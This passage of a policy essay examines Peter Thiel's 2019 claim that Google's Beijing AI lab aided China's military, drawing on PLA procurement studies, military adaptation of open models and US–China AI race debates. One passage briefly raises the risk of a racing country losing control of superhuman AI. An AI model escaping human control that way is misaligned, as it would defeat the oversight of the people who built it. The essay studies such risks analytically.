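In the CNAS brief, Kania and Laskai call China's possible advantage from fusion "unproven" and contrast it with the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth technology, which the American government and private industry had already produced together. Chinese strategists have long regarded the United States as the country with the highest level of fusion, and they have copied some of its methods, including the prize competitions run by the Pentagon's research agency.

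Evidence published in September 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) seems to point the other way. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract in 2023 or 2024. They found 1,560 winning organizations and examined the 338 that had won at least twice. Of these, 243, or nearly three quarters, were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions did.

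State-owned companies still earned the most among the repeat winners. Counting only contracts with a published value, they won $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for companies without reported state ownership and $43.4 million for research institutions. Their average contract was more than four times as large. Of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts, eleven were state-owned companies or defence-affiliated research institutions. CETC, a state electronics group, won the most, with 90 contracts.

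The CNAS and CSET findings are compatible. In 2021, Kania and Laskai compared how well China and the United States draw on civilian industry for defence in general. McFaul and colleagues counted only the PLA's AI suppliers and had no American figures for comparison. Many of those suppliers can be private companies while China still integrates its civilian and military sectors less successfully than the United States does. The 2 per cent estimate also fits, since a few hundred companies can make up most of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers and still be a tiny share of China's high-tech sector.

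The CSET data leave out classified contracts, so they almost certainly understate what the PLA buys. But the researchers relied on what companies disclosed about their owners, and they expect many of the apparently private ones to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million over two years, which is small compared with China's military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

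The universities in the data are more relevant to Google's case. Tsinghua won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University won fifteen. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. An Australian tracker of Chinese defence research rated the university "low risk", so a foreign partner who checked the tracker would have had little warning. McFaul and colleagues stress that these contracts were for work with clear military uses, not for basic research.

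A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in the same two years, on subjects from detecting submarines to making deepfakes. Most offered small budgets and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes. It seems to have written the requests in unusual detail to attract commercial companies that had never worked for it. The requests do not show whether the PLA received anything that worked, or adopted it. They do show that the PLA advertises for civilian technology and pays for it, which it would have little reason to do if it already had a right to all research done in the country.

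Despite such weaknesses, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* that the strategy was a consequential part of Beijing's plan to catch up with the United States and overtake it. She and the CSET researchers describe a market that the state is trying to widen, with some success in AI.

### How a paper from Google's Beijing laboratory could travel

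Suppose that in 2018 a researcher at the Google AI China Center wrote a paper on recognizing small objects in blurred video, intending the method for wildlife cameras. The method would also be useful for finding vehicles in drone footage.

The PLA could get the method most easily by reading the paper. Fei-Fei Li had said that the centre would publish its work, so an engineer at CETC could download the paper on the day it appeared, as they could a paper from Google's offices in California. Moving the author out of Beijing would not prevent this. To do that, Google would have to keep all its research secret, wherever it was done.

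Papers leave out a good deal, however, such as failed experiments and the tricks that made the final one work. The researcher would take that knowledge to a new job, perhaps at iFlytek Digital, the speech-technology company that won twenty of the PLA contracts in the CSET data. Location matters somewhat here, because people trained at a laboratory in Beijing are likely to look for their next job there, although a researcher can learn the same things in California and then move to China. None of the CSET or CNAS work measures how often such moves happen, so the size of this effect is unknown.

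The researcher might also have written the paper with a colleague at Tsinghua, who could use its ideas in a military project. An office in Beijing, with a budget for workshops and conferences, makes such partnerships easier to form, but American institutions also form them from the United States. After a House committee criticized American research ties of this kind in 2024, the University of Michigan ended a partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended one with Tsinghua.

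A forced handover depends most on the laboratory being in China, because Chinese officials can pressure people and seize computers there. The danger would lie in what the researcher had not published, such as code, data or a password to Google's internal systems, since officials would gain nothing by seizing a public paper. The severity would depend on how much of Google's private work the Beijing staff could open. Google did not disclose this in its announcement. An employee elsewhere with relatives in China might also face pressure, and hackers do not need a local office.

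The laboratory could therefore have helped the PLA mainly through the people it trained and any access its staff had to Google's unpublished work. Thiel's case would have been narrower but sounder if he had focused on those two risks. Google reduced both by closing the centre, but the closure did not affect the research it publishes from its other sites.

### Military use of open models

Besides papers, some companies publish trained models that anyone can download and adapt. A Reuters investigation in The Japan Times (2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2 13B, a language model that the American company Meta had released to the public. Some of the researchers were from two institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The team wanted the tool to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. According to The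 Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, they trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them.

ChatBIT is evidence that PLA researchers tried to build an AI tool for military use, but it doesn't show that the PLA has put one into service, and it was built on an already old model. It still shows that the PLA's researchers could get American AI without help from an American laboratory in China. William Hannas of CSET, quoted in Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", given how closely the best Chinese and American scientists worked together.

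By 2025 the PLA also had strong Chinese models to choose from. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of military procurement documents in six months for tools built on the freely downloadable models of DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. Private companies won most of these contracts. BusinessWorld noted that Reuters could not verify all the tenders. Some PLA specialists warned that one DeepSeek model sometimes produced unstable or overly aggressive choices of target.

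Later documents are more specific. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 request for a cyber training range with a connection to DeepSeek and "intelligent attack" functions. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American export rules keep from China, for modelling work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA will benefit from advances in China's civilian AI sector. This is close to what Thiel feared, but it happened without the mandate he described.

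Chinese military researchers also continue to use American models. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it very likely that the PLA was using models from Meta and OpenAI alongside Chinese ones in intelligence work. In August 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This technique, called distillation, requires only a model's answers, so it works even when the company keeps the model itself secret.

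The most recent official evidence is a joint report that the House select committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November. Their investigators found more procurement notices naming DeepSeek, Qwen and the GLM models of Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) notes that the investigators did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and did not say what the visitors discussed. If they are right, the visits may have given the PLA something it could not get by downloading Zhipu's models. Such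 contact is much easier to arrange with a company based in Beijing.

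## AI as a military technology and the US–China race

When Thiel wrote that "A.I. is a military technology", he could have meant that AI has military uses, that those uses matter more than the civilian ones, or that governments should control AI as they control weapons. Nobody in the debate denies the first claim, which Maven and the PLA's purchases confirm. But trucks also have military uses, and few people would be shocked if an American company designed trucks in Beijing, so Thiel needed one of the two stronger claims.

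### Were generals the first users?

In *Good for Google, Bad for America* (2019), Thiel predicted that the first users of the new machine-learning tools would be "generals rather than board game strategists", as had happened with nuclear fission. The board game was Go, in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

If he meant the order literally, he was wrong when he wrote it. Internet companies had used machine learning in search, translation and advertising for years by 2017, when Robert Work complained of his own department's "tentative steps". Language models also came into civilian use first. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites those contracts as evidence of the government's interest in military AI.

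Spending figures also suggest that armies have been customers of a civilian industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centres. The Pentagon figures are annual requests and Microsoft's is a total investment, but the gap is too wide for that difference to matter much.

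Revenue is a poor guide to a technology's importance, though, because a technology can earn most of its revenue from office work and still decide a war. Buchanan (2026) writes in *Vance’s Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are ‘Sleepwalking Into Armageddon’* that forces in the Middle East and Ukraine have used software from Palantir, Thiel's company, to gather data on targets from cameras, sensors and digital surveillance. This is close to the "relatively mundane" computer vision and data analysis that Thiel described in 2019.

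Thiel's remarks on cyberwarfare have held up best. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that in April 2026 the company restricted it to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

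*US AI arms race* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, has tested Mythos on American military networks and used it to look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency did this while the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's products from its supply chain. A senior official who had recently left the government said giving up Mythos would be like "unilateral disarmament".

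Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in Mythos than in the computer vision of 2019. Engineers had to retrain a civilian vision system for military use, which made it a different product. Mythos finds and exploits holes in software, so a company can use it to protect its own network and an intelligence agency can use the same model to break into someone else's. Even so, Anthropic first offered it for defensive use. AI is a mostly civilian technology with great and growing military value. That is reason enough to care who obtains it, but Thiel made the stronger claim that AI is a military technology.

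### Thiel's dismissal of AGI

Thiel also wrote that DeepMind had lasted three times as long as the Manhattan Project and was "not clearly any closer" to AGI. Many people would have agreed in 2019, when DeepMind's best-known achievements were in games, but the remark has since become harder to defend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived.

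Thiel based his case on ordinary machine learning, so this progress doesn't refute it. More capable AI is more useful to an army, so if anything his warning about rival armies has become more serious. His dismissal of stories that set AI against all of humanity is harder to defend. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to build AI much cleverer than people could lose control of it altogether. Its military then couldn't use the AI as a weapon, even if the country were far ahead of China.

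Thiel's claim about how foreign governments saw DeepMind is better supported. He wrote that they had taken the phrase "Manhattan Project" literally. *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's capabilities and American state power. They treated the private company's capabilities as an extension of those of the United States.

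### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, whose investors included Thiel, also compared AI to nuclear weapons that summer. The Intercept (2019) reported that Luckey wanted the United States to pursue AI as it had once pursued nuclear weapons. He told CNBC that America had been able to set the rules for those weapons only because it was ahead.

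Nuclear fission had military uses before civilian ones. Scientists published the discovery in 1939, the American government soon took over the work and made it secret, and the first large product was a bomb. Civilian power stations followed in the 1950s. Private companies, by contrast, have paid for most of the work on AI, published a good deal of it and sold the results to anyone who would pay. In the United States, companies still seem to have the strongest motive and the greatest ability to develop powerful AI, as *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges.

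AI is also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A government that learned how a bomb worked in 1945 still needed years and huge factories to produce the uranium or plutonium. Rivals can copy a trained model, or use distillation to imitate one that its makers keep secret. Lawfare, a national security publication, describes AI knowledge as "leaky" and argues that the competition has no finish line. American experts now think China may be about six months behind or less in the most advanced models.

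Easy copying weakens Thiel's complaint about the Beijing laboratory, because a leak there does less harm if the secret would have got out anyway. In his July speech, Thiel had suggested that Google's managers reasoned this way, and he called it bad reasoning. He is right if a six-month head start matters a great deal, as it might in cyberwarfare, where an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, but the argument is stronger for a published paper on image recognition.

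Cold War arms control depended partly on each side being able to count the other's missiles and bombers, at least roughly, so that a treaty could limit them. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI this way, and that current tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. An inspector visiting a data centre would see racks of chips that might be training a translation program or a tool for attacking power grids. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) judge traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI for similar reasons, and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees little sign of any AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

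The comparison works better for advanced AI chips, which are scarce physical objects that only a few companies can make. A government can restrict them in somewhat the same way it restricts enriched uranium. The Biden administration did this in October 2022 with broad export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Some analysts fear that AI could also threaten nuclear deterrence, which depends on the ability to retaliate. It might find an enemy's missile submarines or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligent AI directed them. But a government that merely feared losing its deterrent might use its nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

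These differences matter for how governments should regulate AI. If they controlled all of it as a weapon, a researcher would need a licence to publish a paper on image recognition, and the rules would badly damage ordinary science for little military gain. It makes more sense to control the chips and the most dangerous abilities. In August 2026 the Trump administration and AI companies discussed reviewing new models for risks involving biological weapons, classified systems and the communications networks linked to nuclear weapons. *US AI arms race* notes that open models are exempt, although anyone can modify them, including a foreign army. In the op-ed, Thiel blamed Google for its choices and did not ask for controls of any kind.

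### The op-ed's place in race rhetoric

Thiel writes of a "rival" in the op-ed and never uses the word "race". But he published it when people in Washington and Silicon Valley were increasingly describing AI development as a race between the United States and China that one side must win. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

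Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that either a real race or the story of one could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that talk of a race reflected some real changes, including China's ambitions and companies' competition for scarce researchers, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. Thiel's op-ed is close to the kind of writing that concerned them, because he treats China's gain as America's loss and makes fun of the idea that research could benefit both.

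The article attracted attention, and in November 2019 Stratfor's *Google's AI Work in China Stirs Questions of Allegiance and National Security* said Thiel had "sparked a debate". There is no evidence that he influenced the official documents that followed, but they share several of his ideas.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, reported that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial AI companies. The second proposal would address Thiel's complaint about Maven.

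The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in 2024. According to Rendall and colleagues, it called for the government to establish "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Thiel had also used the Manhattan Project as a comparison, but he thought a private company had started something like it without understanding what it was doing, and he told readers to forget about AGI.

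The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Like Thiel, the administration wanted the Pentagon to use more commercial AI. But much of the plan is about removing regulation, building data centres and discouraging the states from passing their own AI laws, none of which Thiel had discussed in 2019. Transformer points out that the officials responsible for AI have close ties to a circle of investors that includes Thiel. Those ties give him access to the government, but they are not evidence that his op-ed shaped the plan.

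Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 is probably the closest match to Thiel's argument that an AI company should serve its own country's armed forces. It required "any lawful use" terms in the Pentagon's AI contracts, so contractors had to serve the military on the government's terms. The memorandum also uses the phrase "AI arms race" to refer to states, whereas Colonel Cukor had used it mainly to refer to internet companies.

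### The arguments for and against racing

The best argument for racing is that a lead in AI could be decisive. If an advanced system could disable an enemy's networks or greatly speed up weapons research, a country that slowed down while its rival did not might later be unable to defend itself, however good its intentions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has done much to promote safety work, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. He therefore wants to keep China from getting advanced chips. The PLA's interest in AI and its purchases from Chinese companies make this worry more than hypothetical.

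People who agree that the US is in an AI race with China still disagree about how to win it. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei called selling certain chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted American technology to spread around the world. Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulation. People can use the slogan "win the race" to argue for restricting trade or expanding it, depending largely on what else they believe.

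The critics' main reply is that China may not be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the objection in its simplest form: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." Ó hÉigeartaigh states his view in the title of a later article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Transformer sets out the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about getting AI into ordinary industries. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would probably require. Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have far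 less money than their American competitors.

This evidence is fairly strong on AGI, though a government could pursue a secret programme or change its mind. It is much weaker on military AI, because an army can buy drone software without a national plan for superintelligence, and the PLA has asked for thousands of AI systems. Thiel's argument was about ordinary military applications, not AGI, so the critics' best evidence is mostly irrelevant to it and counts more against the 2024 commission.

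The critics also argue that race rhetoric can produce the race it describes. When each side hears the other say it intends to dominate, people who favour restraint lose influence at home. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on China, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. She recalls a Chinese participant saying that its opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of Cambridge essays in which experts make the same point. Sacks's story is one anecdote, and nobody has measured how much American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy.

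AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes between many people building AI quickly and a situation in which going fast is in each person's self-interest. If an uncontrolled AI would ruin the winner as well as the loser, rushing is a mistake even from a selfish point of view. The case for racing therefore depends on how likely a country is to keep control of what it builds. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can reasonably worry more about China.

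The clearest evidence against race rhetoric concerns regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that states should minimize regulation because outrunning a rival comes first. Companies with money at stake have often used this argument. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and tied every proposal to the rivalry, including looser copyright rules for training data.

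The critics have connections too. Transformer based its article on a paper that the article's author and editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so these works are not independent. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder has also supported OpenAI and some of the think tanks behind the export controls. A self-interested argument may still be correct. In September 2026, however, Amodei proposed that companies slow the growth of their models' abilities, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. All three have much to lose if China overtakes them, so they evidently do not think competition rules out all restraint.

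### Thiel's later statements

Thiel criticized Google again in April 2021, at a Richard Nixon Foundation seminar with former Trump officials. Google had closed its Beijing centre by then, but he objected to its work with Chinese universities and researchers, and said that it was "effectively working with the Chinese military". He repeated the motive he had suggested in July 2019, saying company insiders had told him that they might as well give the technology away "out the front door" because China would steal it otherwise. He did not name them, and Google denied the accusation. He also called Apple "structurally a real problem" because it made its iPhones in China. This had little to do with AI, but it fitted the op-ed's wider complaint about American companies that profit from China.

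By 2026 Thiel had turned his criticism to AI regulation. In May, Pope Leo XIV had called on world leaders to regulate AI in his first encyclical. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, Thiel accused the pope of acting as a "Chinese communist agent", though *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) makes clear he meant that the pope was doing so inadvertently. *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports that the audience laughed. Thiel's reasoning was that if Americans listened to the pope and the Chinese did not, only the United States would slow down.

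He said much the same in a podcast interview in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*. "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope," he said, this time calling the pope a "useful idiot" for the Party.

As in the op-ed, Thiel thinks that people who speak for humanity end up helping China. In 2017 Fei-Fei Li talked about benefits without borders, and Thiel replied in the op-ed two years later that the research would go to China's army. When the pope talked about rules for everyone in 2026, Thiel replied that only Americans would obey them.

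But the later argument wrongly assumes that China leaves its technology companies alone. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), a critical account from the left, notes that a Chinese regulatory crackdown after 2020 wiped $2 trillion off the country's technology sector. Beijing did this for its own reasons and might still refuse limits on the PLA, but it is quite willing to slow its companies down. Thiel's position is also hard to reconcile with his claim that AI is a military technology. Governments regulate private weapons makers very closely, so putting AI in that category is an argument for regulating it, at least nationally.

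In closed lectures in Nashville that autumn, Thiel put his objection in religious terms. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that he described AI regulation as a path towards "one world government", which he associates with the Antichrist. Buchanan quotes another recording from Thiel's lectures on the subject, in which he says, "We're all scared to death that we're sleepwalking into Armageddon." In the full passage, Thiel is describing a fear that he says "pushes us very hard towards peace at any price", though the headline presents his words as a prediction.

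Thiel's dislike of peace at any price fits well with the op-ed, in which he accused American leaders of indulging China for decades. His fear of global regulation is harder to reconcile with it. He wanted readers to take seriously that some people would use AI against others, as they had used nuclear fission. Governments responded to the nuclear danger partly by making agreements with their enemies. Thiel did not discuss such agreements in the op-ed, and he never explained how two countries that both saw AI as a weapon would avoid fighting a war with it.
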